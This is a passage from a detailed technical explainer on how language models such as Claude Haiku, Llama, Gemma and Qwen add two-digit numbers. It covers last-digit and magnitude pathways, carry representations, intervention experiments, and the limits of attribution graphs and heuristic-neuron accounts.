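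The late feature isn't needed for the right answer here, because 95 would still lead 92 by 11 points to 8 without it. But it makes the model much more confident in 95. A model converts logits to probabilities by raising e to the power of each one and dividing by the total. The 3-point lead without the feature therefore makes 95 about 20 times as probable as 92, and the 6-point lead with it makes 95 about 400 times as probable.

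The answer also depends on the relative weight of the two kinds of evidence. If ending in 5 were worth only 2 points and the late feature were missing, 95 would get 7 points and score below 92.

### How accurate the estimate has to be

Numbers ending in 5 are 10 apart. If the model gets the last digit right and gives it enough weight, it picks the number ending in 5 that is closest to its estimate of the sum. An estimate of 92 is 3 away from 95 and 7 away from 85, so the model answers 95. An estimate of 90 would be equally far from both, and an estimate of 88 would lead to 85. So the estimate has to be off by less than 5 for the model to get the right answer.

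For an estimate e and a last digit d, the rule is

answer = d + 10 × round((e − d) / 10)

where "round" means rounding to the nearest whole number. With e = 92 and d = 5, (92 − 5)/10 is 8.7, which rounds to 9, and 5 + 90 = 95. Any estimate between 90 and 100 gives the same result. This is a summary of what the added scores achieve, and nothing in the graph suggests that Haiku carries out the rounding as a separate step.

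The rule explains how a model can give exact answers even though its size features are so imprecise. The last-digit pathway eliminates nine out of every ten candidates, and those that remain are far enough apart for a rough estimate to identify the right one.

Any ten consecutive numbers contain each last digit exactly once, so if the size features narrow the total to ten consecutive numbers, the last digit determines the answer. A "sum ~92" feature that was equally active on every total from 85 to 99 would be too broad, because 85 and 95 are both in that range and both end in 5. To distinguish them, the model would need either several overlapping features or one whose activity differed between 85 and 95.

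### Why the tens digits are not enough

Suppose the magnitude pathway used only the tens digits of 36 and 59. The total could then be anything from 30+50=80 to 39+59=98. That range includes both 85 and 95, so a last digit of 5 would leave two possible answers.

The total depends on whether there is a carry: it is 85 if the ones digits add up to 5, and 95 if they add up to 15. The same ambiguity arises for every last digit except 9, because two digits can add up to 9 but not to 19.

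A model with only this information would often get the sum wrong. Of the ten pairs of ones digits that give a last digit of 5, six produce no carry (0+5, 1+4, 2+3 and their reverses) and four produce one (6+9, 7+8 and their reverses). For a number in the thirties plus one in the fifties, the model would do best to answer 85 every time, which would be right for six of the ten pairs. The best choice for each last digit is right for 75 of the 100 pairs of ones digits, so a model with only the tens digits of both numbers and the exact last digit of the sum could get at most 7,500 of the 10,000 sums right. Haiku gets all of them right, so it must use more information than that.

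The extra information does not need to be very precise. Knowing one number exactly and the tens digit of the other would be enough. For example, 36 plus a number in the fifties is between 86 and 95, and the only number in that range that ends in 5 is 95. Knowing both numbers to within less than 2.5 would also be enough, because the errors would add up to less than 5.

Haiku's graph has features that could supply this detail, including input features for exactly 36 and exactly 59, and the moderate-precision lookup-table feature ~36 + ~60, which is finer than "thirties plus fifties". The broader feature ~40 + ~50 might not be enough by itself. If the labels were exact, ~40 + ~50 would add up to 90, halfway between 85 and 95, while ~36 + ~60 would add up to 96. The labels are too loose for a real calculation, but the example shows why a second, finer size path would be useful.

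### Three sums and the errors to expect

The following sums all have the tens digits 3 and 5, but they make different demands on the two pathways.

| Sum | Ones digits | Possible totals, given the tens digits and the last digit | Estimate must lie between | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36+59 | 6+9=15 | 85 or 95 | 90 and 100 | 95 |
| 35+59 | 5+9=14 | 84 or 94 | 89 and 99 | 94 |
| 31+54 | 1+4=5 | 85 or 95 | 80 and 90 | 85 |

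Changing 36+59 to 35+59 lowers the total by only 1. The same estimate of 92 works for both sums, so the last-digit pathway has to distinguish them. It uses the _6 + _9 cell of the addition table for the first sum and the _5 + _9 cell for the second.

In 31+54, the tens digits and the last digit of the answer are the same as in 36+59, so the size estimate has to fall below 90. If it stayed at 92, the rule would give 95 instead of 85. This is the harder case for the magnitude pathway, because each number is only 5 smaller than in 36+59.

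If only the last-digit pathway failed, the answer to 36+59 should be a nearby number such as 93 or 96. If only the magnitude pathway failed, it should be a number ending in 5, such as 85 or 105. An answer of 85 would not be good evidence for this account, because forgetting the carry also gives 85. An answer of 105 would be better evidence, because the school method would need a carry of 2 to reach it, and adding two digits never carries more than 1. An estimate of the size, however, can be too high as easily as too low.

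### Where the carry could be in Haiku

A feature for the carry would appear as a small triangle in every block of the operand plot. Neither the drawing for 36+59 nor the classification of addition features in *Circuit Tracing* includes such a feature.

The parallelogram constraint allows "at least" conditions such as "the ones digits add up to at least 10", so a single unit could detect a carry without the lookup step that "sum = _5" needs. The architecture therefore doesn't explain why such a unit is absent.

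To get every sum right, Haiku must still have information about the carry in some form, even if no single feature represents it. When two sums have the same tens digits and their answers end in the same digit, the answers can differ only if one sum has a carry and the other doesn't. For example, 31+54 is 85 and 36+59 is 95, so the model has to treat them differently.

The graph suggests two places where the carry could be. One is the size estimate, which has to be higher for 36+59 than for 31+54. The other is the lookup-table features, since _6 + _9 is active only on sums with a carry and _1 + _4 only on sums without one. "Sum = _5" responds to both, so it loses this distinction. Later features could in principle get the carry directly from the lookup-table features, but the known direct effect of _6 + _9 supports both 85 and 95, so the size estimate is the more likely source.

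*Modular Arithmetic* (2025) describes separate circuits for each digit in other models. Such circuits would also need a way to pass the carry from the ones to the tens.

### A direct test for the carry

In *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) tested whether two open models, Llama-3.1 8B and Google's Gemma-2 2B, have an internal variable for the carry. Llama is the more relevant comparison because it treats a two-digit number as a single token, as Haiku does, while Gemma splits numbers into digits.

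The test starts with the school method, written as a small program with a variable for the carry. The researchers run the language model on two sums, copy part of its internal activity from one run into the other, and see how the answer changes. They then do the same with the program's carry and compare the two answers.

For example, 17+25=42 involves a carry, while 30+47 does not. Copying the carry from 30+47 into 17+25 changes the carry from 1 to 0, so the program answers 32 instead of 42. If copying some part of Llama's activity also changes its answer to 32, that part behaves like the carry on this pair. The score is the percentage of pairs on which Llama and the program give the same answer.

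The benchmark compares several ways of choosing what to copy. The most successful on Llama was distributed alignment search, which uses about 30,000 examples to learn a set of directions in the model's activity. For the carry, it learned 16 directions. The researchers tried every layer at two positions in the prompt, the second number and the last token.

An early set of pairs, which differed in the carry but otherwise matched closely, could not distinguish the carry from the answer's tens digit. In the pair 17+75=92 and 11+71=82, for example, removing the carry from the first sum gives 82, but so does replacing the tens digit of its answer with the tens digit of the other answer. On these pairs, the carry appeared to emerge in Llama's middle layers at the last token, but an intervention that copied the answer's tens digit would have produced the same result as one that copied the carry.

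Randomly chosen pairs of sums distinguish copying the carry from copying the answer's tens digit. For example, copying the carry from 30+47 into 17+25 would change the answer from 42 to 32, while copying the tens digit would change it to 72. On random pairs, Mueller and colleagues report "a total failure".

The published scores average the two sets of pairs. The best layer scored 65% in Llama and 44% in Gemma. By a rough calculation, an intervention that changed nothing would average about 25%. It would be right on none of the matched pairs and on about half the random pairs, since the two sums in a random pair often have the same carry. An intervention that copied only the tens digit of the answer would be right on all the matched pairs and a few random ones, for an average a little above 50%, which is not much below Llama's 65%.

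Mueller and colleagues offer two explanations. The models may have no carry variable, or they may represent it in a non-linear way that these methods can't find. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) gives a similar caution about its own failed attempts to control carries in the open model Olmo-3.

Results for other variables also show why a low score at one layer is weak evidence that a model lacks a piece of information. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) used distributed alignment search on a Llama model and scored 96.6% for the sum, so the method can work on addition. At the same layer, the method scored only 62% and 64% for the two numbers being added, even though the model can't add without information about them.

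### A carry feature that Llama does not need

In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) returned to the carry test with Llama-3.1 8B and got a much better result, which turned out to be misleading. Ordinary distributed alignment search can only rotate the model's activity before choosing which coordinates to copy. Sutter and colleagues also let the search stretch and skew two of those coordinates. With this small change, the search found something that could be copied between sums with the effects expected of a carry. For instance, copying a carry of 0 from 18+11 into 27+64 should change the answer from 91 to 81.

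The researchers then examined the two-dimensional plane that the search had found at layer 20. They moved sums to different points on the plane and recorded how the answer changed. One direction separated sums with a carry from sums without one, but both groups lay in a region where the answer stayed the same. Moving sums along a second direction, at right angles to the first, raised or lowered the answer by 10. The search had connected the two directions, so a difference along the first produced a movement along the second. The researchers call this a parasite feature because it combines two directions that the model itself does not use together.

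They also removed the whole plane from the model's activity at that layer. Llama's accuracy on two-digit sums fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing random planes left it at 99.1% on average. Almost half of two-digit sums involve a carry, so accuracy should have fallen much further if Llama relied on this plane to carry. This evidence isn't conclusive because, as Sutter and colleagues point out, models can sometimes compensate for a missing part. But in a further test, they could use the same carry-sorting direction to change the answer by amounts other than 10, which is hard to reconcile with a genuine carry.

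One direction cleanly separates the two kinds of sum, so information about the carry is easy to read from Llama. It's much less clear that the model uses this information to choose the tens digit. *Addition in Four Movements* (Yan, 2025) makes the same distinction. Probes, which are small classifiers trained to read information from a model's activity, can find signals related to the carry in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, but that doesn't prove that the model's computation depends on them. Sutter and colleagues also leave open the possibility that Llama uses a carry stored in a non-linear form.

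### The carry as a continuous quantity

All of these tests look for a carry that is either 0 or 1. In *The Shape of Addition*, Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) propose that models estimate a continuous quantity and then round it down to get the carry. Their main experiments used Qwen3-4B, an open model from Alibaba, on 10,000 sums of three 10-digit numbers.

Qwen writes these answers one digit at a time from left to right, so it needs the carry from columns whose digits it hasn't written yet. How many columns ahead it has to look depends on the sum. In 256+142, the tens digits add up to 9, so whether there is a carry into the hundreds depends on the ones digits. Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025), in *The Lookahead Limitation*, found that models usually get the digit right when looking one column ahead is enough, and often get it wrong when they need to look further. Looking one column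 ahead is always enough for the tens digit when adding two two-digit numbers.

Wen and colleagues call their continuous quantity the carry potential. For a given column it is

Φ = r₁/10 + r₂/100 + r₃/1000 + …

where r₁ is the total of the digits one column to the right, r₂ the total two columns to the right, and so on. The true carry is Φ rounded down. For the hundreds column of 123+392+136, the tens digits add up to 14 and the ones digits to 11, so Φ = 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51 and the carry is 1.

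Probes on Qwen's final layer, at the fifth digit of the answer, identified the true carry with 96.8% accuracy. Rounding down the output of a probe for the carry potential gave the right carry 92.1% of the time. These results show that information about the carry is present, but not that Qwen calculates the carry by rounding.

Qwen's mistakes are better evidence for that. If the model estimates Φ with some random error and then rounds down, it should make most of its mistakes when Φ is close to a whole number. Let δ be the fractional part of Φ and σ the typical size of the error. The predicted chance of a wrong carry is

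P(error) = Q(δ/σ) + Q((1 − δ)/σ)

where Q(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable exceeds z. The first term covers estimates that fall below the correct range, and the second those that rise above it. The best fit for Qwen was a σ of about 0.05. At Φ = 1.5, the predicted chance of an error is practically zero. At Φ = 1.98, it is about 34%.

The observed errors followed this curve fairly well, with an R² of 0.80, where 1 would be a perfect fit. In one test, 657 of the 705 wrong fifth digits were off by exactly 1, as expected from a wrong carry. The fitted σ rose to 0.12 for sums of four numbers and 0.25 for sums of five. Qwen3-8B and Google's Gemma-3-4B had similar error patterns, with an R² of about 0.7.

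Wen and colleagues also tried to change the carry directly. They averaged Qwen's final-layer activity over cases where it correctly wrote 4 after a carry of 1, and separately over cases where it correctly wrote 5 after a carry of 2. Pushing the activity from the first average towards the second changed the output from 4 to 5, and cases near the boundary needed a smaller push. This is weaker evidence than the error pattern because the two averages differ in the digit Qwen is about to write as well as in the carry. A push towards 5 in the last layer could therefore produce a 5 even if the direction had nothing to do with carrying.

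The researchers haven't located the circuit that does the addition. They chose models that treat each digit as a separate token, and they expect the carry to be more entangled with other information in models that, like Haiku, group digits together.

The carry potential nevertheless suggests how a model could handle carries without a separate feature for them. For two numbers with tens digits p and q and ones digits u and v, the potential in the tens column is (u + v)/10, and the total divided by 10 is

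total/10 = p + q + Φ

For 36+59, the total in tens is 3 + 5 + 1.5 = 9.5. Any estimate of the total finer than the tens digits allow therefore includes an estimate of the carry potential. In Haiku, the carry may simply be part of the estimated size.

Rounding the estimate down to get the tens digit could give a different answer, though. Suppose a model estimates 35+54, which is 89, as 91. Rounding down gives a tens digit of 9, and with the correct last digit the answer becomes 99. Haiku's method would choose the number ending in 9 that is closest to 91, which is 89, so the same error in the estimate would be harmless.

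This difference could be tested on a model that makes mistakes, such as Anthropic's 18-layer model, which gets roughly 140 sums wrong. If the model rounds down, its errors should fall mainly on totals that end in 9 or 0, where a small error in the estimate crosses a multiple of 10. If it instead chooses the nearest number with the right last digit, errors should be no more common on those totals than on others, provided that its estimates are equally accurate for all totals.

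## What the interventions show and how far the graph can be trusted

The graph for 36+59 directly describes only the replacement model, so Ameisen and colleagues also interfered with Haiku's own activity during the sum. They suppressed one group of features at a time and recorded the effect on the other groups and on the answer.

### How to suppress a feature

A feature contributes its activation a times its output weights to the MLP outputs. To change its strength, the researchers multiply a by a factor M and adjust the MLP outputs to match. The adjustment is

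change = (M − 1) × a × output weights

Setting M to 0 would remove the features. For 36+59, the researchers set M to −1, so every feature in the group took the negative of its normal value. This changes the MLP outputs twice as much as removing the features would, and features that normally strengthen later features now weaken them.

Ameisen and colleagues call their choice of intervention strengths "somewhat ad-hoc and empirically driven". In inhibition experiments, setting features to zero often did not change the output meaningfully. They suspect that their interventions capture only part of each mechanism, so stronger interventions are needed to make up for the rest.

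A cross-layer feature writes to many layers, and the researchers change its contribution over a range of them. They fix the MLP outputs inside the range in advance, so a change in one layer can't alter the MLP outputs of the others. Otherwise the researchers might count one effect twice, since a feature's effect in layer 3 may already be a consequence of its effect in layer 2. After the last layer of the range, Haiku's MLP layers run normally, and their outputs can change as a result of the intervention. The attention patterns keep their values from the original run throughout.

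### Which results the method guarantees

Some effects follow from the arithmetic of the experiment. In the made-up example from the explanation of edges, a feature had a total input of 3, of which 2 came from "add a number ending in 9". Flipping that input turns the 2 into −2, so the total falls to −1 and the feature becomes inactive. This must happen if the feature sits within the range of layers that the researchers control, because the graph and the experiment use the same weights and the same fixed attention.

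For this reason, Lindsey and colleagues say that confirming such direct effects is trivial in some cases. The informative effects are the indirect ones that appear after the range ends. In the chain from _9 through "add _9", _6 + _9 and "sum = _5" to the answer 95, suppressing _9 weakens "add _9" more or less automatically, but whether the later features and the answer also change depends on Haiku's own MLP layers.

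The indirect effects can fail to appear either because other mechanisms that the graph misses overwhelm them or because the chain exists only in the replacement model. Lindsey and colleagues give the most weight to changes in the model's output, because outputs are easy to interpret and the method does not force a particular result.

The experiments held attention fixed, so they can't show whether suppressing the 6 would normally change which tokens the "=" position attends to. The researchers also typically tried several end layers and used the one with the largest effect, which makes the effects look bigger than an arbitrary choice of layer would. This matters less for whether the pathways are separate, because a large effect on the answer doesn't require one pathway to fail while the other keeps working.

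### Two pathways that fail separately

Suppressing the last-digit feature on either number, _6 on the 36 or _9 on the 59, disabled the whole last-digit pathway. The activity of _6 + _9, "sum = _5" and "sum = _95" fell, while the magnitude pathway, including "sum ~92", stayed mostly intact. Suppressing the rough-size features ~30 or ~59 weakened the low-precision lookup-table features and the estimate of the sum but did not affect the last-digit pathway.

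This is good evidence that the two pathways are separable on this sum. If Haiku had a single representation of the total that the researchers had merely labeled in two ways, damaging either kind of input should have harmed both the rough estimate and the last digit.

The answers support the same conclusion. Haiku confidently answered 98 with _6 suppressed, and it answered 91 with _9 suppressed. Both answers have the wrong last digit but are within 4 of the correct total, as expected if the last-digit computation fails but the size estimate still works.

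For the rough-size inputs, Ameisen and colleagues discuss the effects on other features rather than on the answers. If only the size estimate failed, the expected error would be an answer such as 85 or 105. Such an answer would complement the 98 and the 91, and would be stronger evidence than a fall in the activity of nearby features.

### Why 91 is a warning

Ameisen and colleagues suggest that Haiku might answer 98 because suppressing the 6 leaves 9 as the only last digit, so the last-digit pathway behaves as if it were adding 9 to itself. The sum, 18, ends in 8, and the size estimate supplies the 9 in the tens place. This is plausible because Haiku has a _9 + _9 lookup-table feature that takes input from "add _9".

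The same reasoning fails when the 9 is suppressed instead. The remaining 6 should give 6+6=12 and an answer of 92, but Haiku answered 91. Ameisen and colleagues warn that "such numerology must be taken with a grain of salt".

One correct guess out of two is weak support. If each suppression simply replaced the 5 with one of the nine other digits at random, the chance of at least one correct guess would be

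1 − (8/9)² ≈ 21%

A better test would be to suppress _6 on many sums and check whether _9 + _9 becomes active each time.

The graph therefore helps to predict which part of the answer will go wrong, but not which digit will replace the right one. That's understandable, because JumpReLU never produces a negative activation, so flipping a feature to a negative value puts Haiku in a state it would not normally reach. Weaker features that the drawing leaves out may then determine the digit.

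### The spread of answers, and another clue about the carry

Suppressing the _6 + _9 lookup-table features spread Haiku's answer over a range of about 5 numbers. Because this removes the model's main source of information about the last digit, the spread roughly shows how precise the size estimate is. Any ten consecutive numbers contain each last digit only once, so a range of 5 is comfortably narrow enough for the last digit to determine the answer.

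The result is also evidence about how the model handles the carry. In column addition, 6+9=15 supplies both the last digit and the carried 1, so losing this step should make the tens digit uncertain too. Some answers should then fall in the 80s as well as the 90s, including some that are wrong by about 10. A spread over five neighbouring numbers fits better with a size estimate that already includes the carry. The answers 98 and 91 are less informative on this point, because a person who misread one of the ones digits could also reach them by carrying. For example, 39+59 is 98.

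Suppressing the late feature "sum = _95" spread the answer over a wider band, which Ameisen and colleagues tentatively attribute to the "sum ~92" features. Adding up scores can produce such a spread even though the earlier last-digit features should still favour numbers ending in 5. In the made-up scores used earlier for 36+59, the late feature added 3 points to 95. Flipping it to −3 lowers the total for 95 from 14 to 8. This ties 95 with 92 and puts it only one point ahead of 85, 91 and 93, so no answer stands out.

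The difference between the two spreads may not mean much, because the effect of an intervention depends on how many features are in the group and how strongly they connect to others. For example, when Ameisen and colleagues suppressed a group with only one feature on a prompt about an acronym, the effect was minor at M = −1 but clear at M = −5.

### How often do graphs predict interventions?

Ameisen and colleagues also tested their graphs more systematically. On 20 prompts, they removed every feature in turn, measured how the activity of later features changed, and compared these changes with the influence the graph assigned to each feature. The rank correlation was 0.72, where 1 would mean the graph put all the effects in the right order. Each intervention covered three layers, so some of this agreement probably comes from direct effects the method nearly guarantees.

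A broader test compared the local replacement model with the original after the same disturbance. One layer later, the two models' activity had changed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 means identical directions), but the normalised squared error was already about 0.4. The differences grew over later layers, and the replacement model became much worse at predicting the size of a change than its direction.

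The interventions on 36+59 followed the same pattern. Haiku's features rose or fell roughly as the graph implied, but its exact answers were harder to predict.

The interpretability company Goodfire, an outside group, has also tried the method on a numerical task, though not on addition. For *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, it trained a cross-layer transcoder for GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model. The prompt was "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", which the model should complete with a later year. Earlier research had found neurons that promote years after the starting year and suppress those before it.

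The transcoder had about 590,000 features, with an average of 79 active per token. Some promoted large numbers, as expected, and others responded to whether a number is odd or even. But one of the most influential features promoted 62 even when the starting year was 90, whereas the neurons' effect depended on the starting year. Goodfire considers the results a successful replication but notes that transcoders may divide a computation differently from neurons. A similar difference could exist in Haiku's addition.

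### What the features miss

Haiku's transcoder has a normalised error of 21.7%, so, roughly speaking, its 235 or so active features per token miss about a fifth of the activity in the MLP layers. Error nodes stand in for the missing activity in each graph, but they don't explain it.

The errors matter a great deal when nothing corrects them. Ameisen and colleagues replaced all the MLP layers of their 18-layer model with features and ran it without corrections. The resulting model's most likely next token matched the original's in 50% of cases. The test was demanding because it used only passages where the original model was right but less than 80% confident. The 50% figure isn't an estimate for Haiku, whose transcoder is less accurate, and it comes from general text rather than sums.

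Activity missing from the graph weakens claims that something is absent more than claims that something is present. Suppressing the _6 + _9 features changed Haiku's answer, so they correspond to something that matters in Haiku, whatever the error nodes contain. But the error nodes could contain a carry feature, so its absence from the graph is only weak evidence that Haiku doesn't have one.

Even a transcoder with no error could produce the right outputs in a different way from the original model. For example, it may split smooth geometric structure into separate features.

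Pruning removes still more. Ameisen and colleagues measure a graph's completeness by how much of the input to its important nodes comes from features that remain in it. For one acronym prompt, the default pruning reduced the graph from 236 nodes to 55 and its completeness score from 0.87 to 0.70. The simplified drawings deliberately omit more features, and the researchers chose not to measure how much of the model's behaviour these drawings explain.

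### One sum, chosen because it worked

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs provide "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the prompts they have tried. The cases they published are successes, and they say even these capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. Haiku's handling of an arbitrary prompt may therefore be less tidy than its handling of 36+59.

Addition is less vulnerable to this selection than most of the other examples, because the operand plots and virtual weights cover all 10,000 sums. But the interventions described here concern only 36+59, and each graph describes only one prompt, so they don't establish that suppressing _6 would work equally well on 26+49. Lindsey and colleagues also tested the _6 + _9 feature in one very different setting, a journal citation. None of these experiments shows how Anthropic's later models add.

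The hand-chosen groups add further uncertainty. Suppressing several features together can show that the group matters, but not that each feature does what the group's label says. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that this validation is coarse. Ideally, a graph would predict the effect of changing any single feature at any layer.

The features in a group may also change from one prompt to the next. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with the word "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them, not even a "say during" feature. If the same is true of some addition features, a box such as "sum = _5" could contain different features on different sums.

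### An automatic search on Gemma

An automatic method might not choose the same groups as people do. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) used the language model GPT-5 mini to label features and group them into supernodes. The features came from Google's Gemma-2-2B, with a separate transcoder for each layer. GPT-5 mini described each feature using five passages that activated it and the output tokens it promoted or suppressed, then grouped the descriptions.

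To name the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model has to identify Texas before it can answer Austin. On 97 of 100 prompts of this kind, the pipeline found a group for the intermediate state or country. Suppressing these groups made the correct answer less likely.

The pipeline was much less successful on addition. Patel and colleagues ran it on about 200 sums of two- and three-digit numbers, which produced 1,885 supernodes. They then used a language model to sort the supernodes' names.

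| Kind of name | Supernodes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens in the prompt, such as a digit or the plus sign | 1,228 | 65% |
| Producing a number | 542 | 29% |
| An arithmetic mechanism | 12 | 1% |
| Other | 103 | 5% |

The two graphs shown in detail have groups with names such as "plus sign" and "year digits", but none for a size estimate, a lookup step or a carry.

This could mean that Gemma adds differently from Haiku, that the labels are too vague, or that the mechanism described for Haiku is wrong. Patel and colleagues blame the labels, and there are good reasons to agree. Ameisen and colleagues made similar mistakes when they relied on text examples, and they needed operand plots to distinguish _6 + _9 from "sum = _5". The pipeline doesn't use operand plots, or each feature's layer, position, or connections to other features. A feature for the 9 in 59 and a later feature for adding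 a number ending in 9 could therefore get nearly the same description.

The groups also scored well on standard tests of interpretability. In one test, a language model had to pick out which of ten feature descriptions belonged to a group. It was right 87% of the time on the addition graphs, compared with 10% for random guessing. But a coherent group may still not reveal what its features do in the calculation. The description "numbers ending in 9", for example, doesn't distinguish a feature that recognises an operand from one that helps to add it.

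Gemma writes numbers one digit at a time, and the graphs shown in detail cover only the first digit of the answer, which is the 5 in 114+405=519 and the 1 in 60+90=150. This explains part of the result. The model does not need the last digit of the sum at that point, so there is little reason to expect a last-digit lookup step. But it does need some estimate of the size. For 60+90, it has to determine that the total is at least 100. Vague labels are the most likely explanation for the missing size estimate.

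The result is weak evidence against the mechanism in Haiku, because the experiment didn't examine Haiku, and its labels might have missed the mechanism even if it had. Running the pipeline on the 18-layer model's features, whose roles in addition are already known, would test the labelling. If the pipeline failed to identify those roles, the labelling would be at fault. Drawing operand plots for Gemma's features would show whether Gemma has a similar mechanism.

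### Automatic clusters on a sum in Llama

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADAG*, used a method that relies much less on general text. They traced circuits through individual neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, without a transcoder, for all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100. For each neuron, they measured how much its activity depended on each token of the prompt and how much it contributed to each of the most likely answers. An algorithm then grouped neurons with similar profiles into 256 clusters, and language models labelled the clusters.

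For 18+24=42, the resulting circuit includes a cluster labelled "sums near 42" and another that is active when the sum is even. Both resemble the kinds of sum features found in Haiku. The first is active for totals near 40 and near 140, so it responds to the total's approximate position within a hundred, not just its size. No label in this circuit describes a lookup step for 8+4, which would give the last digit of 42.

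Rough sum features are less likely to be an artefact of Anthropic's transcoder or of hand-chosen labels, because they also appeared in another company's model, in a study that used neurons grouped by an algorithm. The result also suggests that labels are more informative when they come from behaviour on sums than from general text. But Llama and Gemma differ in many ways, including how they split up numbers, so the two studies don't isolate the effect of the labelling.

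The interventions were less encouraging. Arora and colleagues steered each of the 57 clusters in the circuit separately, once by setting its activity to zero and once by doubling it. The most likely answer was 42 every time, usually with a probability above 90% and never below 70.3%.

Some smaller changes did fit the labels. Removing one of the clusters for even sums raised the probability of 41 to 2.8% and of 43 to 1.5%. With most other clusters removed, neither number was among the five most likely answers. But removing the "sums near 42" cluster barely changed the probability of 42, which was still 93.8%. The main alternative to 42 was usually 18, the first number in the question, so weakening the calculation mostly made Llama more likely to repeat a number from the prompt.

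The method can find clusters that control an answer. When Arora and colleagues asked Llama for the capital of the state containing Dallas, removing one cluster changed the most likely answer from Austin (96.5%) to Texas (93.4%). They used 64 clusters for that task and 256 for addition, so each addition cluster may cover a smaller part of the computation. Several addition clusters also have very similar labels, such as "correct addition sums" and "correct diverse sums". If many clusters support the same answer, removing one should have little effect.

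The Llama result doesn't directly contradict the Haiku result, because Ameisen and colleagues chose groups that seemed important and flipped the sign of their activity, which is twice as large a change as setting it to zero. Still, the Llama result leaves the roles of most clusters unconfirmed, including "sums near 42". A more comparable experiment would suppress all the size clusters at once. If Llama estimates the size separately from the last digit, the answer should change to another number ending in 2, such as 32 or 52.

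## Evidence from individual neurons: many rules of thumb, or one circuit per digit

Two other studies of addition analyze a model's own neurons instead of transcoder features, so transcoder errors can't distort their results. One describes addition as a large collection of rules of thumb, and the other describes it as a separate circuit for each digit of the answer. Neither study examined Haiku.

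### A bag of heuristics

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues asked whether language models do arithmetic by a general method or by remembering their training data. They studied the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3 and two older open models, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J, on the four basic operations with numbers from 0 to 300. Most of the paper's details concern Llama 3 8B, which represents each number below 1,000 as a single token.

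They first looked for the parts of the model that matter by copying the output of one attention head or MLP layer at a time from one prompt to another. For addition, six attention heads and the MLP layers accounted for 97% of the model's performance. Three of the heads, used for all four operations, copy information to the "=" sign from the first number, the operator and the second number respectively. From layer 16 on, the MLP layers write the answer at the "=" sign, and about 200 neurons per layer (1.5%) are enough to get it right.

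The researchers plotted the activity of these neurons against the two numbers in the prompt, and Anthropic later adapted the idea for its operand plots. They defined types of heuristic from the patterns they recognised, such as "the answer is between 150 and 180", and used an algorithm to compare every neuron with every type. If a type covers k prompts, the score is

score = (how many of the neuron's k strongest prompts fit the type) / k

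and the neuron belongs to the type if the score is at least 0.6. For neurons that promote answers directly, "strongest" also takes into account how much the neuron raises the logit of the correct answer. For each operation, 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons matched at least one type. The threshold is lenient, since up to 40% of a neuron's strongest prompts can fall outside the type.

Most of the types have a counterpart in Haiku.

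| Condition | Example in Llama 3 8B | Similar feature in Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| Range of one number | first number from 0 to 50 | add ~57 |
| Remainder or digits of one number | remainder 2 after division by 5 | add _9 |
| Range of the total | total from 240 to 270 | sum ~92 |
| Digits of the total | total ends in 64 | sum = _95 |
| Both numbers equal | promotes 0 in subtraction | – |
| A separate condition on each number | – | _6 + _9; ~36 + ~60 |

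To check that these neurons matter, Nikankin and colleagues set all the neurons of one type to zero. Accuracy on prompts that fit the type fell from about 95% by an average of 29 points, and it fell less on other prompts. Llama still got most answers right because several types of neuron support each answer. The same redundancy could explain why, in the *ADAG* experiments on 18+24, Llama kept answering 42 whichever cluster the researchers removed.

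Next, for each prompt, they removed only neurons of the types that should apply to it. This reduced accuracy far more than removing the same number of neurons of other types. In Pythia, removing 25 matching neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero, even at early stages of training.

Llama's mistakes don't seem to come from a shortage of heuristics. In a sample of 50 correct and 50 incorrect answers, the incorrect ones had more matching neurons on average, but those neurons gave the right answer slightly less support in total.

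### Where is the lookup step?

The types include nothing like _6 + _9, the step that Lindsey and colleagues call key in Haiku. A neuron that responded only to _6 + _9 would be active on 1,800 of the sums in the grid from 0 to 300, while "the total ends in 5" covers 9,060. If its remaining top prompts were random, it would score only about 0.26 for "the total ends in 5", so it would be among the 9% of neurons that matched no type. The researchers inspected some of those by hand and found no clear patterns, although a regular grid of dots should be easy to recognise. Neurons that respond only to sums like _6 + _9 are therefore probably rare in Llama 3 8B.

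Llama's design may be one reason. Its neurons are gated, meaning that each one computes two weighted sums of its inputs, passes one through a nonlinear function, and multiplies the result by the other. The parallelogram constraint, which stops an ordinary unit from detecting a total directly, doesn't apply to a product. Suppose the two weighted sums are (total − 4) and (6 − total), and the nonlinear function sets negative values of the second to zero. The product is 1 when the total is 5, and zero or negative for every other whole number. A single gated neuron with access to the size of each number can therefore detect pairs that add to 5, such as 1+4 and 2+3, without a lookup step.

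This raises a doubt about Haiku's lookup-table features. The transcoder's features are not gated, so if Haiku's neurons are, the transcoder may need two steps to imitate what a neuron does in one. But Nikankin and colleagues report similar results for Pythia and GPT-J, which have ungated neurons. Those models add with only 30% and 23% accuracy, compared with 97% for Llama 3 8B, so they are weak evidence about what accurate addition requires.

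### Does a bag of heuristics count as an algorithm?

Nikankin and colleagues conclude that language models use "neither robust algorithms nor memorization". Whether this is true depends on what "algorithm" means.

An algorithm usually means a fixed procedure that gives the right output for every permitted input. A bag of heuristics can meet that definition. For example, 30 rules are enough to add any two numbers below 100. Ten of them detect the last digit of the total, and twenty detect its range (0 to 9, 10 to 19, and so on up to 199). Each rule that applies adds one point to every number that fits it. For 36+59, the rules "ends in 5" and "from 90 to 99" apply, and only 95 gets two points. This method gives the right answer to all 10,000 sums, and the order in which the points are added makes no difference.

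Calling a neuron a "heuristic" can also obscure how much computation it depends on. In this example, a model has to do most of the addition, including the carry, to recognise that 36+59 is between 90 and 99. Classifying a neuron by when it is active and what it promotes doesn't explain how it gets its input. The graph for Haiku at least proposes an explanation, based on the lookup-table features.

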